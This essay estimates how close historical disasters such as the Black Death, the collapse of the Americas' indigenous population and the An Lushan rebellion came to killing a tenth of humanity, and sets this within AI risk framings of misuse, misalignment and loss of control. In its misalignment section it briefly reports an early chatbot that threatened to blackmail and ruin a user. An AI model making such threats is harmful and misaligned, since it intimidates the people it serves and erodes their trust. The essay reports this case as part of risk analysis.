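# How a tenth of humanity has died in the past, and which of those causes AI could bring about

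## What it means for a tenth of humanity to die

A global catastrophe is an event that does grave harm to people across the world. Disease, famine, war and the collapse of states account for nearly all the events in which a large share of humanity died, and they often struck together. Since the middle of the twentieth century, people have added nuclear weapons, then engineered organisms, and now artificial intelligence to the possible causes. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the academic literature, describes three routes from AI to a global catastrophe. AI could make wars more destructive or help a military crisis escalate. It could advance other sciences, such as biology, faster than people learn to govern them. Or people could lose control of a highly capable system. War and disease have killed on a vast scale before, so the historical record has some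 bearing on what AI could bring about.

Researchers disagree about how many deaths make a catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that Bostrom and Ćirković proposed 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation uses a tenth of the world's population. Ten million deaths is a far lower threshold, about the number of people who ordinarily die every two months. Here "catastrophe" means an event that causes the deaths of more than a tenth of all living people within five years, unless the text states another threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute used the same definition in a 2022 forecasting tournament, as the Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Extinction Tournament* explains.

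*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses the loss of 10% and 25% of humanity as its two thresholds and calls both "partly arbitrary". The 10% threshold is meant to mark a loss with some precedent, and the 25% threshold a loss with none.

### A tenth in numbers

The United Nations projected a world population of 8.30 billion for 1 July 2026, according to Statistics Times' *World population*. A tenth of that is 830 million people. *All countries*, a table from the French national institute for demographic research (INED), puts Europe's population at 743 million, so an event that killed everyone in Europe and no one elsewhere would kill less than a tenth of humanity.

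People also die all the time without any catastrophe. The UN projection for 2026 is 63.63 million deaths, or about 174,000 a day, as Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2026) reports. If that rate simply held, the figures would compare like this:

| | Deaths | Share of 8.30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One normal year | 64 million | 0.8% |
| Five normal years | 318 million | 3.8% |
| The threshold, on top of normal deaths | 830 million | 10% |
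| All deaths in five years that just reach the threshold | 1,148 million | 13.8% |

Normal mortality alone would reach 830 million deaths in about thirteen years, so the threshold counts excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without the event. If it counted all deaths, normal mortality would account for more than a third of the deaths needed to reach it, and an event that killed 512 million people, about 6% of humanity, would count as one that killed a tenth. The distortion would also grow with time. The UN expects annual deaths to rise to about 123 million by 2100 as populations age, and five years of normal mortality at that rate would kill roughly 6% of the people then alive.

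Excess deaths are uncertain because nobody can observe the expected number. Statisticians estimate it, usually from the years before, and the estimate gets worse as the records get thinner. Subtracting expected deaths also leaves out some real victims. If an epidemic kills a frail man in its first year, but he would otherwise have died of heart disease in its third, he adds nothing to the excess over the full five years.

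### Exposure and lethality

A single multiplication covers every cause of mass death in the chapters below:

**global share killed = share of humanity exposed × share of the exposed who die**

ÓhÉigeartaigh puts the toll of the 1918 influenza pandemic at 1% to 5% of the world's population, based on estimates of 17.4 million to 100 million deaths. About a third of humanity is commonly said to have caught it. If so, between 3% and 15% of those infected died. A pandemic that infected a third of humanity today would reach about 2.8 billion people. To kill a tenth of humanity, it would have to kill at least 30% of them, twice the highest figure for 1918.

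The formula implies that an event that reaches less than a tenth of humanity cannot kill a full tenth, even if everyone it reaches dies. An event that reaches half of humanity must kill one in five of the people it reaches, and one that reaches everyone must still kill one in ten.

Who counts as "exposed" depends on the cause. In an epidemic, the exposed are the people who become infected. Epidemiologists call the share of the population that becomes infected the attack rate, and the share of infected people who die the infection fatality rate. In a famine, the exposed are those who lose the means to get food. In a war, they are those within reach of the armies or the weapons, and in a state collapse, those who depended on what the state provided.

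A hazard rarely kills a fixed share of the people exposed to it. Kemp and colleagues treat any risk as having four determinants: hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. Vulnerability and response act mostly by changing that share. In their example, a cyclone wrecks a region's electricity supply shortly before a heatwave, and the heat kills more people than it otherwise would because they have lost their protection against it.

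Death rates differ between places, so the total has to be calculated by working out the deaths in each group and adding them up. An event that killed 30% of the people in countries holding a fifth of humanity, and 5% of everyone else, would kill 6% plus 4% of humanity, or a tenth. The death rate among those exposed also rises with the number of people exposed, because hospitals and relief systems fail when a great many people fall ill or go hungry at once.

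### Three hard cases

If some new cause killed a tenth of today's population over a century, it would add 8.3 million deaths a year, about 13% more than normal. That would be terrible, but the world's population would still grow by some 60 million a year. If the same number of people died within five years, there would be 166 million extra deaths a year, more than the 132.5 million births the UN projects for 2026, and the population would shrink by nearly 100 million a year. The definition excludes the slow case because the two differ so much in their effects on society and in how much time people have to respond.

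The five-year test excludes a longer disaster unless its worst five consecutive years killed more than a tenth of humanity. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of humanity, but over a few decades, and doubts whether anything in recorded history meets the test. Kemp and colleagues allow "years or decades", which would include both.

A population can also shrink without any extra deaths. The UN expects the world's population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) summarises a study by the demographer Samir KC that looks further ahead. In the study's central scenario, long-run fertility settles at 1.75 children per woman and the population falls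 by 58% between 2100 and 2300, to about 4.2 billion. That drop is far larger than a tenth, but it is not a catastrophe in the sense used here, because nobody in the scenario has to die early.

Headcounts can also understate deaths. If births somehow held steady through a disaster that killed 830 million people in five years, the world's population would fall by only about 490 million, because births would still outnumber deaths from other causes. A historian with only two censuses, one from before a plague and one from after, has to work out how much of the change came from deaths, missing births and migration.

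It is hardest to decide whether a catastrophe killed people when most of them die long after the initial shock. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would enter the upper atmosphere and dim the sun for years, and crops would fail. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate by Xia and colleagues that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. Reisner and colleagues, whom he also cites, expect less soot and a milder outcome. On the higher estimates, most of the dead would starve, many in countries that were not bombed.

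Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses a version of this puzzle: which consequences of an event are part of the catastrophe. We naturally count the drownings in the Boxing Day tsunami as part of that catastrophe. It is less clear whether the educational and economic damage in the years after COVID-19 belongs to the catastrophe, though she thinks it arguably does. But if every later consequence counts, helping a stranger across the road could be a catastrophe if an unlikely chain of events led from it to a world dictatorship a century later. One remedy she considers is to count only consequences that are reasonably predictable, or that would still have followed if the starting conditions had been slightly different.

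By that test, famine deaths after a nuclear war count, because scientists can model in advance how soot would lead to failed harvests and hunger, even if they disagree about how strong the effect would be. The five years are then the five-year period with the most deaths, whenever it falls after the shock. A long delay still makes the count less certain, because researchers have to estimate further ahead how many people would have died anyway.

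### Catastrophe, extinction and collapse

A catastrophe that only just met the threshold would leave about 7.5 billion people alive, roughly as many as there were in 2015. Extinction is much harder to bring about. ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that its cause would have to kill virtually everyone in every kind of environment where humans live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or have children. He knows of no credible account of a natural pandemic doing this as the primary cause, and he thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to do it directly. Part of the reason, according to Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, is that people live scattered over the planet, some go for months without outside contact, and some have several years' worth of stored food. Evidence that a danger could kill a tenth of humanity is therefore weak evidence that it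 could kill everyone.

Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe is the usual starting point. It covers events in which intelligent life that began on Earth dies out too early, or survives but permanently loses most of its chance of a worthwhile future. Because the concept concerns the whole future, a death toll is not enough to determine whether an event qualifies. Greaves gives the example of an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, which could happen without a tenth of humanity dying. A plague could also kill a billion people without being an existential catastrophe, if the survivors rebuilt and humanity's long-run prospects stayed much as they were.

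Collapse describes what happens to institutions. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* defines societal collapse as a steep decline in a society's capacity to perform essential functions such as providing food, housing and security. Kemp and colleagues require the loss to be relatively rapid and enduring, and add that it can lead to large increases in mortality. Neither definition includes a number of deaths. The collapse of civilisation would be the same failure worldwide. State collapse is narrower and means that a government loses the ability to tax, keep order and deliver relief across its territory. It can be a cause or a result of mass death.

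### Misuse and misalignment

Most accounts of how AI could contribute to a disaster focus on who, or what, intends the harm. Misuse means people using an AI system to do harm on purpose. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a hacker who gets an AI system's help in attacking critical infrastructure. The paper counts only harm that goes against the developer's wishes. The definition here also includes harm the developer intends, because a government could build a system to kill people and then use it.

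Misalignment means an AI system pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an early version of a leading chatbot that occasionally produced threats nobody had asked for. One user reported a message saying that it could blackmail and ruin them. According to the report, it is unclear whether such incidents foreshadow anything more harmful.

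The two can combine, as when a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help it. Shah and colleagues also list two kinds of risk that fall outside both. Mistakes include an AI agent overloading a power line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems when no single one of them is at fault. Both kinds matter for famine and state collapse, which have caused a great deal of harm that nobody intended.

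When the chapters below discuss weapons, or anything else that could help someone do harm, they give only the conclusions of public assessments and leave out methods, materials and targets.

### Four questions for every cause

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues divide the path to extinction into three stages: how a disaster starts, why people fail to stop it before it becomes global, and how it reaches everyone. The last stage does not fit events that kill a tenth of humanity and then stop, so the questions for each cause of mass death are what starts it, what spreads it, what kills people, and what ends it.

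What starts a disaster, what spreads it, what kills people and what ends the dying are often quite different. In a nuclear winter, war starts the disaster, smoke in the upper atmosphere spreads it, and hunger kills people. The dying ends when the sky clears and harvests recover, or when the survivors find other food. A study of only how the disaster starts would cover missiles but overlook the grain stores that could keep people alive.

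The questions also correspond to the parts of the formula. What spreads a disaster determines the share of humanity exposed, what kills determines how many of the exposed die, and what ends the disaster limits both. On spread, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish disasters that are large from the start, those that grow in a few very large steps, and those that grow in many moderate steps, as an epidemic does from person to person.

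AI could matter at any of these points, and evidence about one is little help in judging the others. A system that made it easier to start an epidemic would not necessarily make the disease spread further or kill a larger share of the people who caught it. A failure in the systems that move food or run hospitals might raise the death toll of a disaster already under way, even if it didn't start one.

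## Which past events came near a tenth

Historians cannot show that any event in recorded history killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Black Death, the plague that crossed Europe and the Middle East in the mid-fourteenth century, comes closest, and the higher estimates of its death toll exceed that threshold.

| Event | Years | Duration | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
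| Plague of Justinian, first wave | 541–544 | 3 years | 5.6 million (2.7%) | 13 million (6.5%) |
| An Lushan rebellion, China | 755–763 | 8 years | 13 million (5.6%) | 36 million (about 15%) |
| Mongol conquests | 1206–1227, or longer | 21 years, or most of a century | 40 million (9.5%), under Genghis Khan only | about 20%, later conquests included |
| Black Death | 1346–1353 | 7 years | 21 million (5%) | 68 million (17%) |
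| Americas after European arrival | 1492–1600 | about a century | 39 million (8%) | 72 million (14%) |
| Fall of the Ming dynasty, China | 1635–1662 | 27 years | 25 million (4.6%) | – |
| Taiping war, China | 1850–1864 | 14 years | 20 million (1.6%) | – |
| 1918 influenza | 1918–1920 | 2 years | 17.5 million (0.9%) | 100 million (5.3%) |
| Second World War | 1939–1945 | 6 years | 50 million (2.2%) | 85 million (3.7%) |
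| Great Leap famine, China | 1959–1961 | 3 years | 15 million (0.5%) | 55 million (1.8%) |
| COVID-19 | 2020–2023 | 4 years | 15 million (0.2%), to the end of 2021 | 27 million (0.3%) |

The percentages are shares of the people alive at the time, and a dash marks an event with a single estimate. Muehlhauser calculated many of them in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* For wars and rebellions, he started from the death tolls in Matthew White's popular history of atrocities, then checked White's reasoning and main sources. For pandemics, he made his own estimates. The death counts in the Mongol, Ming and Taiping rows are rough conversions of his percentages.

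The modern events are the best documented, and none comes near a tenth. The highest figure for the 1918 influenza is 100 million deaths. Fabiano, in *What was the deadliest natural catastrophe?*, traces it to the last paragraph of a 2002 paper by Johnson and Mueller, who added up about 50 million deaths from published records, then suggested without explanation that the real toll might be twice that. In 2017 Muehlhauser put the toll at 60 million. In 2018 Spreeuwenberg and colleagues estimated 17.5 million and argued that any toll above 25 million needs implausible assumptions, such as that censuses around the world missed the fall in population.

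For COVID-19, Our World in Data's *What were the death tolls from pandemics in history?* (2023) uses The Economist's estimate of 27 million excess deaths by November 2023. For the period up to the end of 2021, the World Health Organization estimated 14.8 million, The Economist 17.8 million and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation 18.2 million. These estimates are fairly close, and no death toll from before the twentieth century is known that well. But even large errors would not change the conclusion that the modern events fell short of a tenth of humanity. The Taiping war, for example, would have to have killed six times as many people as Muehlhauser estimates to reach a tenth.

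### Adding up the Black Death

Fabiano builds the global toll of the Black Death from three regions. Estimates for Europe run from a quarter of the population to two-thirds, and he uses a third. Europeans made up about a sixth of humanity, so a third of them comes to 5.5%. The historian Michael Dols estimated that a third of the people of Syria and Egypt died. Fabiano applies that rate to the whole of the Middle East and North Africa, which adds 1.5%. For China he has almost no records to go on. He assumes that China lost people at half Europe's rate, which adds another 3%:

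**5.5% + 1.5% + 3% = 10%**

The total is exactly 10%, so a modest change to any of the three numbers would move it above or below the threshold. Without the deaths in China, it is 7%. If Europe lost half its people and the other two numbers stay the same, it is nearly 13%. If China lost nobody, Europe would need to have lost just over half its population for the total to pass 10%.

Muehlhauser instead estimated the number of deaths in each region. For his lowest plausible figure, 20.9 million, he assumed that a quarter of 75 million Europeans died, along with between a quarter and a third of the people in the affected parts of the Middle East and North Africa, and nobody in Asia. For his highest, 68 million, he assumed that 60% of 80 million Europeans died, along with a third of a larger Middle Eastern population, and 15 million people in Asia, "even though we have no direct evidence of this".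 He then took the geometric mean of the two, 37.7 million, or 9.7% of humanity. Fabiano describes the range as 5–15%, but 68 million is about 17% of the world population implied by Muehlhauser's 9.7%.

The two central estimates differ by less than a percentage point, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Fabiano's estimate reaches 10% only if the Chinese deaths are included. Muehlhauser's reaches it partly because he uses a smaller world population, of which Europeans are about a fifth, and partly because he averages two extremes. Neither has any direct count from east of the Middle East.

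The Chinese deaths may also date from an earlier century. In 2014 the historian Robert Hymes suggested that plague had struck northern China more than a hundred years before it reached Europe. Monica Green writes in *Putting Asia on the Black Death Map* that his hypothesis is now central to a shift in how historians see the pandemic. The first outbreaks in China that fit the description of plague followed Mongol sieges between 1213 and 1222. If most of China's plague deaths happened then, they should be counted with the Mongol conquests, and the toll for 1346–1353 falls towards 7% of humanity unless Europe lost far more than a third of its people.

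### Europe's silent regions

The European death toll therefore matters most, and historians have raised their estimates of it over time. Ole Benedictow, in *The Complete History of the Black Death* (2021), draws on about 300 local studies and considers 60% a cautious estimate of the share of Europeans who died. John Aberth estimates 51–58%. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama extrapolated from an earlier compilation and get 39% for Western Europe. Our World in Data follows Benedictow and Aberth and gives 50–60%, or about 50 million people.

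All of these figures are based on places that kept good records, mainly parts of England, France, Italy and Spain. Benedictow himself writes that only England has a demographically sound estimate of its national death rate, and that estimate is for the countryside. No direct evidence of the pandemic exists for Bohemia or Finland, so historians have used rates from elsewhere. Many of the numerical records also come from towns, where crowding may have made the plague worse, although at least three-quarters of the people in every European region lived in the countryside.

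Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues (2022), in *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe linked to spatial heterogeneity*, looked for evidence in pollen rather than written records. Medieval grain farming took a lot of labour. If half the people in a region died, the survivors could not have kept farming all the fields, and shrubs and then trees would have grown on the abandoned land. Pollen from the crops, weeds and trees settled in lakes and bogs, where it can last for centuries.

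The team collected 1,634 pollen samples from 261 sites in 19 present-day countries and grouped the sites into 21 regions. They sorted the plants into four groups: cereals, pasture plants, trees and shrubs that colonise abandoned fields within about ten years, and trees that take decades to arrive. For each region they compared the average for 1250–1350 with the average for 1351–1450, and resampled the data 10,000 times to see whether chance could explain the difference. To check the method, they compared Sweden and Poland, where cereal pollen changed in line with each country's payments of a papal tax.

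Cereal pollen fell sharply in parts of Scandinavia, France, south-western Germany, Greece and central Italy, which fits the written records. In Ireland, much of Iberia and much of central and eastern Europe, farming held steady or grew. According to The New York Times (2022), 7 of the 21 regions changed catastrophically. When the team shortened the comparison to 50 years on either side of the plague, cereals moved in the same direction as in the longer comparison in 20 of the 21 regions.

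Aberth told the newspaper that trade and travel tied medieval Europe together too closely for whole regions to escape, and that immigrants might have taken over land left by the dead. Izdebski answered that the recorded migrations were far too small, and asked where the newcomers would have come from if half the people had died everywhere. Curtis (2022) argues in *Reduction in grain pollen indicates population decline* that a fall in grain pollen does not have to mean deaths in the Black Death. Izdebski and colleagues partly agree, since plague came back around 1360 and some of the decline may date from then, but that would lower the toll of the first wave. Similarly, Joris Roosen found that later outbreaks in Hainaut, in today's Belgium, caused spikes in inheritance taxes at least as large as the Black Death's.

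The pollen data cannot be used to estimate a new death toll, because no method yet converts them into numbers of people and the samples are on average 58 years apart, too far apart to isolate a five-year disaster. The study also has no usable data for the Low Countries or for central and northern England, and England has the best evidence for very high mortality. In Poland, where the pollen suggests growth, historians disagree about whether the plague arrived at all. Guzowski notes that one of them, Robert Gottfried, estimated the population loss there at a quarter.

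Still, the results make a uniform death rate of 50% or 60% hard to defend, and abandoning it could greatly reduce the global total. If, for illustration, the 21 regions were equally populous, the seven worst-hit lost half their people and the rest lost a tenth, Europe would have lost 23% of its population, a little under 4% of humanity on Fabiano's figures. Even with his full allowances for the Middle East and China, the world total would be about 8%.

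### The Americas after 1492

The collapse of the indigenous population of the Americas is the other disaster whose central estimate is around a tenth of humanity. In *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (2019), Koch, Brierley and colleagues estimate that this population was 60.5 million in 1492 and had fallen by 90% by 1600, mainly because of epidemics, but also because of war, slavery and hunger.

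Nobody took a census before the Europeans came, and the epidemics often spread ahead of them. Researchers have estimated the earlier population from tribute lists, army sizes, the number of houses in a settlement and the area of land farmed. Their estimates differ enormously, even when based on the same document. The Dominican friar Bartolomé de las Casas reported that 4 million people had lived on Hispaniola, the island now divided between Haiti and the Dominican Republic. Scholars using his report have produced figures from 60,000 to 8 million.

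Koch and colleagues collected 119 published estimates for seven regions, without trying to decide which were right, and combined every estimate for one region with every estimate for the others. The middle half of the resulting totals lies between 44.8 million and 78.2 million. A second statistical method gave 64.1 million. This procedure summarises what scholars have published, and it gives weak studies the same weight as strong ones. If most of the published estimates are too high, or most are too low, the total will be too.

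Newson (1993), in *The Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples of the Americas, 1492-1650*, traces estimates of the Americas' population before European contact from Alfred Kroeber's 8.4 million in 1939 to Henry Dobyns's 90–112.5 million in 1966. Kroeber and like-minded scholars dismissed early accounts as exaggerated and made little allowance for disease. Dobyns worked backwards from the number of survivors, using death rates from well-recorded epidemics among people without immunity. Newson considers the low figures untenable and notes that few researchers accept the highest. She thought William Denevan's 53.9 million, which drew on many detailed regional studies, would gain more support, and it falls within Koch and colleagues' range.

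The 90% figure is less precise than it looks. Koch and colleagues found only seven regional estimates of the population after the epidemics, too few to combine in the same way. So they took the median of several published totals for the whole hemisphere in 1600, which was 6 million, and subtracted it from the starting population. That gives a loss of 54.5 million, with a middle range of 39.0–72.4 million, or 87–92%. The percentage range is narrow because it reflects uncertainty only in the starting population. Published estimates of the surviving population go up to 14.4 million, though some are for dates as late as 1700. If 14.4 million people were alive in 1600, the loss was about 46 million, or 76%.

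The 54.5 million is strictly the fall in population, though Koch and colleagues call it deaths. Almost everyone alive in 1492 would have died by 1600 anyway. The population fell because so many people died early and the survivors had too few children to replace them. Newson stresses the fall in births, which she thinks historians have neglected, and points out that a population shrinking by just 1% a year halves in 70 years.

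If there were about 500 million people in 1500, a common estimate, the loss was 11% of humanity, with a range of 8–14%. A much smaller share died in even the worst five years. Koch and colleagues cite estimates that smallpox killed 30–50% of Mexico's people in 1520, and that another epidemic killed 80% in 1545–1548. If Mexico had about 20 million people before the first epidemic, those rates imply 6–10 million deaths in the first and 8–11 million in the second, each about 2% of humanity.

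### Registers that lost their people

The Tang dynasty's registers listed 52.9 million people in China shortly before the general An Lushan rebelled in 755. In 764, a year after the rebellion ended, they listed 16.9 million. The difference is 36 million people, about 15% of humanity at the time, and Steven Pinker gave that number as the death toll in *The Better Angels of Our Nature*. If that were right, the rebellion's toll would rival all but the highest estimates for the Black Death.

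Most specialists think the registers lost many people who had not died. Officials kept the registers to raise taxes, labour and troops. A family that fled south, or that lived under a governor who no longer reported to the court, disappeared from the register without anyone dying. After 755 the Tang court lost control of many provinces and could no longer update its lists. Registrations had also dropped earlier, from about 9 million households under the previous dynasty, the Sui, to about 3 million under the early Tang. Richard Guisso, in the *Cambridge History of China*, attributes that drop to officials who failed to register people.

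Growth rates also suggest that the count of 17 million people in 764 was too low. John King Fairbank, a historian of China at Harvard, estimated that the empire had about 80 million people in 875. Reaching that number from 17 million would have required growth of 1.4% a year for more than a century, which is extraordinarily fast for a premodern farming society. The rebellion's real death toll is unknown. White later used 13 million, which fits Muehlhauser's 5.6%, but that figure depends on a judgement about how much of the recorded drop to discount, and the real toll could be well below it.

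Deng (2003), in *Fact or Fiction?*, thinks historians have become too quick to reject the registers. He complains that John Durand, whose 1960 study shaped the field, got a smoother curve by dropping about 70% of the official counts, and that later authors simply guessed. Deng argues that real populations rise and fall, and that a smooth curve hides the disasters. He adds that villagers took turns to register their neighbours and that the state could check separate tax lists against each other. Those safeguards are a good reason to trust the registers in settled times, but a much weaker reason to trust them in 764, when the rebellion had just broken the chain of reporting from the villages to the capital.

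The largest death tolls for the Mongol conquests come from the same kind of subtraction. Fairbank put China's population at 110 million in 1190, and the Mongol government's count a century later came to roughly 60 million. A great many people certainly died in between, but the difference also includes everyone the new rulers failed to count. Even Deng, who defends the numeracy of Chinese officials, makes an exception for the Mongol period, when illiterate men held official posts.

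Farther west there are no registers, and the chroniclers are no more reliable. Hungary's king wrote to the pope that the Mongol invasion of 1241–42 had turned his kingdom into a desert. In *Contextualizing the Mongol Invasion of Hungary in 1241–42*, Laszlovszky, Pow and colleagues (2018) compared such accounts with buried coins, burnt villages and unburied skeletons. They found that the destruction was concentrated on the Great Hungarian Plain, while parts of the south-west suffered little. Estimates of Hungary's losses run from 10% to 50%, but Laszlovszky and colleagues consider all of them hypothetical because nobody knows how many people lived there before the invasion. No one can confidently add up deaths from the Mongol conquests region by region, as Fabiano does for the plague.

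### How the time window changes the answer

A popular figure for the Black Death is 200 million deaths, which would be about half of humanity. Muehlhauser traced all the citations back to a 1988 *National Geographic* article about fleas. The article gave 200 million as the total for three plague pandemics, centuries apart, and cited no source. Later writers used that total for the Black Death alone.

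The plague of Justinian shows the same problem on a smaller scale. It began in the eastern Roman Empire in 541 and kept returning until about 750. For the first wave, Muehlhauser applied the 20% death rate that Dionysios Stathakopoulos finds plausible for Constantinople to the whole empire of 28 million people. That gives 5.6 million deaths, or 2.7% of humanity. An older model, which Stathakopoulos rejects, puts the city's death rate at 48%. Even if that rate had held across the empire, 13 million people would have died, or 6.5% of humanity.

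Fabiano deliberately assumed the worst and estimated that the plague killed 200 million people over its full two centuries. He divided those deaths by the 4.5 billion people born during the pandemic and got 4.4%. Both the assumption and the division are legitimate, but the result isn't comparable with the share of living people who died in a single wave. About 200 million people were alive in 541, so dividing two centuries of deaths by that year's population would wrongly suggest that the plague killed nearly everyone.

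Muehlhauser ends his count for the Mongol conquests at Genghis Khan's death in 1227, partly because White gives no figure for the later conquests and partly because including them would stretch the event over nearly a century. His estimate of 9.5% of humanity covers 21 years, which averages 2.3% per five years. The Astral Codex Ten estimate of about 20% covers a longer period and is no better supported. Using a longer period can also combine separate disasters. Muehlhauser notes that the First World War and the 1918 influenza together killed about 4.1% of humanity.

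### Bottlenecks in prehistory

Some geneticists have argued that humanity came much closer to disaster before recorded history. Their evidence is that people today are genetically more alike than they would be if the population had always grown steadily. Fabiano explains the reasoning with an urn that holds eight red balls and two blue ones. If you put the ball back after each draw, the chance of getting only red is about one in ten with ten draws and almost one in three with five. Just as fewer draws are more likely to miss the blue balls, a small population loses rare gene variants faster than a large one.

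Fabiano reports a modest consensus that the effective population outside Africa fell by 40–90% sometime in the last 120,000 years or so. Effective population is roughly the number of people who pass on their genes, and it is usually much smaller than the number alive. The eruption of the Toba supervolcano in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago is one proposed cause, but in the most comprehensive study Fabiano found, the two best-fitting models have the decline starting 90,000 and 87,500 years ago.

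His summary table lists this bottleneck as an event that killed 40–90% of the world, which is a stronger claim than the genetic evidence supports. The decline happened over hundreds of generations, and a population can lose diversity without unusual numbers of deaths. Koch and colleagues give the example of the Americas, where diversity was low because the founding group was small. Many geneticists now explain the bottleneck outside Africa in the same way, as the result of a small group leaving the continent.

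Two other proposed bottlenecks are no easier to use, because the evidence cannot date a loss to within five hundred years, let alone five. Some 5,000 to 7,000 years ago, the effective number of men, but not of women, seems to have dropped by 60–80%. Fabiano mentions wars between early settlements as a possible cause, but the same pattern would appear if a few men fathered most of the children. In 2023, Hu and colleagues inferred a much older crash, to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 900,000 years ago. Other geneticists have since argued that the method Hu's team used produced the signal.

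### Which events pass

| Test | On central estimates | On high estimates |
|---|---|---|
| More than a tenth within 5 years | None, with the Black Death on the line | Black Death |
| More than a tenth within 30 years | None, with the Black Death and Genghis Khan's conquests just short | Black Death; An Lushan rebellion, if the registers are taken literally |
| More than a tenth within about a century | Americas after 1492 | Americas, Black Death and the Mongol conquests as a whole; An Lushan rebellion, if the registers are taken literally |

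The An Lushan rebellion is not in the top row because 36 million deaths spread evenly over eight years would mean that just under a tenth of humanity died in any five-year period. The toll would reach a tenth if the killing and hunger were concentrated in a few of those years, but the 36 million figure is too doubtful for that to matter much.

The five-year limit excludes few of the Black Death's victims. The plague lasted about seven years, but most of the deaths in Europe fell between 1347 and 1352. Whether it killed a tenth of humanity depends mainly on how many people died in Europe. Benedictow believes Europe lost well over half its people, in which case the Black Death passed a tenth even if it never reached China. If Europe lost a third or less, the total reaches a tenth only if millions of people also died in China in the same few years, and the newer evidence places the plague there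 a century too early.

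## How disease killed on this scale

The Black Death and the epidemics in the Americas are the strongest candidates for having killed a tenth of humanity, largely because infections multiply. An army can kill only where it goes, and someone has to feed and pay every soldier, while a microbe needs no further help once it is spreading. If each case led to two more, one case would lead to more than a billion new cases at the thirtieth step.

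### The epidemic formula

In an epidemic, the general formula for mass death becomes:

**deaths = population × attack rate × infection fatality rate**

Historians usually have to estimate a medieval city's infection rate from its death toll and the disease's fatality rate. Benedictow's *The Black Death* estimates that plague killed 60% of the people of Florence in a few months, and about 80% of those who fell ill. If both figures are right, three-quarters of the city caught it. For the 1918 influenza and COVID-19, the death tolls are better known than the infection rates. The table again uses an infection rate of a third for the 1918 influenza, and assumes, for illustration, that 80% of people had caught COVID-19 at least once by November 2023.

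| | Population | Attack rate | Fatality rate | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A city of 100,000 in 1348, at Florence's rates | 100,000 | 75% | 80% | 60,000 (60%) |
| 1918 influenza, middling estimate | 1.9 billion | 33% | 8% | 50 million (2.6%) |
| COVID-19 | 8 billion | 80% | 0.42% | 27 million (0.3%) |

On these figures, COVID-19 infected about as large a share of its population as plague did in Florence, but plague was almost two hundred times as likely to kill the people who caught it.

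The Florentine attack rate is very high even for plague. Krauer, Viljugrein and Dean (2021) collected records of plague outbreaks in Europe and the Mediterranean from the fourteenth to the nineteenth century for *The influence of temperature on the seasonality of historical plague outbreaks*. Where they knew the size of the population, they estimated how many people had caught the disease by dividing the deaths by 66%, their figure for the share of untreated patients who die. The median attack rate was 11%, so about 7% of the population died. In places with more than 100,000 people, the attack rate never exceeded 25%. Most of these outbreaks came long after the Black Death, so either the first wave reached several times as many people as a typical later one, or the estimate for Florence is too high.

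### Where the plague came from

Plague is mainly a disease of wild rodents. The bacterium that causes it, *Yersinia pestis*, persists among them in regions called reservoirs and occasionally spills over into people. Benedictow places the start of the Black Death near the Caspian Sea in 1346, but genetic evidence now points farther east. Spyrou, Musralina and colleagues (2022), in *The source of the Black Death in fourteenth-century central Eurasia*, studied two cemeteries near Lake Issyk-Kul in Kyrgyzstan. An unusually large number of the gravestones date from 1338 and 1339, and some give "pestilence" as the cause of death.

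The team extracted DNA from seven of the dead and found the plague bacterium in three. It differed by only two mutations from the strain that killed people across Europe a decade later, and appears to be that strain's direct ancestor. The most closely related older strains still live in the surrounding Tian Shan mountains, mostly in marmots and their parasites, so marmots may have been the source.

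Spyrou and colleagues date the plague bacterium's split into its main modern branches to the first half of the fourteenth century. Some researchers had argued that the split happened in the early thirteenth century, as Mongol armies carried the bacterium across Asia. The later date weakens the genetic argument that plague reached China at that time, although an older strain could still have caused outbreaks there.

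Nobody knows how the disease travelled from Kyrgyzstan to the Black Sea, but the people in the cemeteries belonged to trading communities with links across Eurasia. In the autumn of 1346 plague broke out in a Mongol army besieging Kaffa, an Italian trading post in Crimea, and then inside the town. According to Benedictow, the Italians fled by sea the following spring and took the plague with them.

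### Rats, fleas and lice

In the traditional explanation, black rats carried plague into people's homes and rat fleas passed it on. According to Benedictow, plague takes 10 to 14 days to kill most of a rat colony. The fleas go hungry for about three days and then bite people, who fall ill three to five days later and usually die three to five days after that. The first human death therefore comes about 23 days after the infection reaches the rats. In Penrith, in northern England, a stranger died of plague in 1597 and the next case followed 22 days later.

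The seasonal timing of plague outbreaks suggests that some kind of insect spread the disease. Norway had more than thirty waves of plague between 1348 and 1654, and none was a winter epidemic. In England, the deadliest season moved from winter to late summer after 1348. Krauer and colleagues found that outbreaks tended to grow at temperatures between about 12°C and 22°C, and none grew below 4°C. Plague can also infect the lungs and spread through coughing, but diseases that spread that way usually do well in the cold.

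It is harder to say which insect was responsible. When plague struck India and Hong Kong in the late nineteenth century, officials found tens of thousands of dead rats but relatively few human cases, whereas the medieval outbreaks killed far more people. Dean's *Plague and human ectoparasites* compares death records from nine European outbreaks with mathematical models of three routes of transmission: rats and their fleas, coughing, and the fleas and lice that live on people. The model of human fleas and lice fitted best in seven outbreaks, and the other two were too small to tell.

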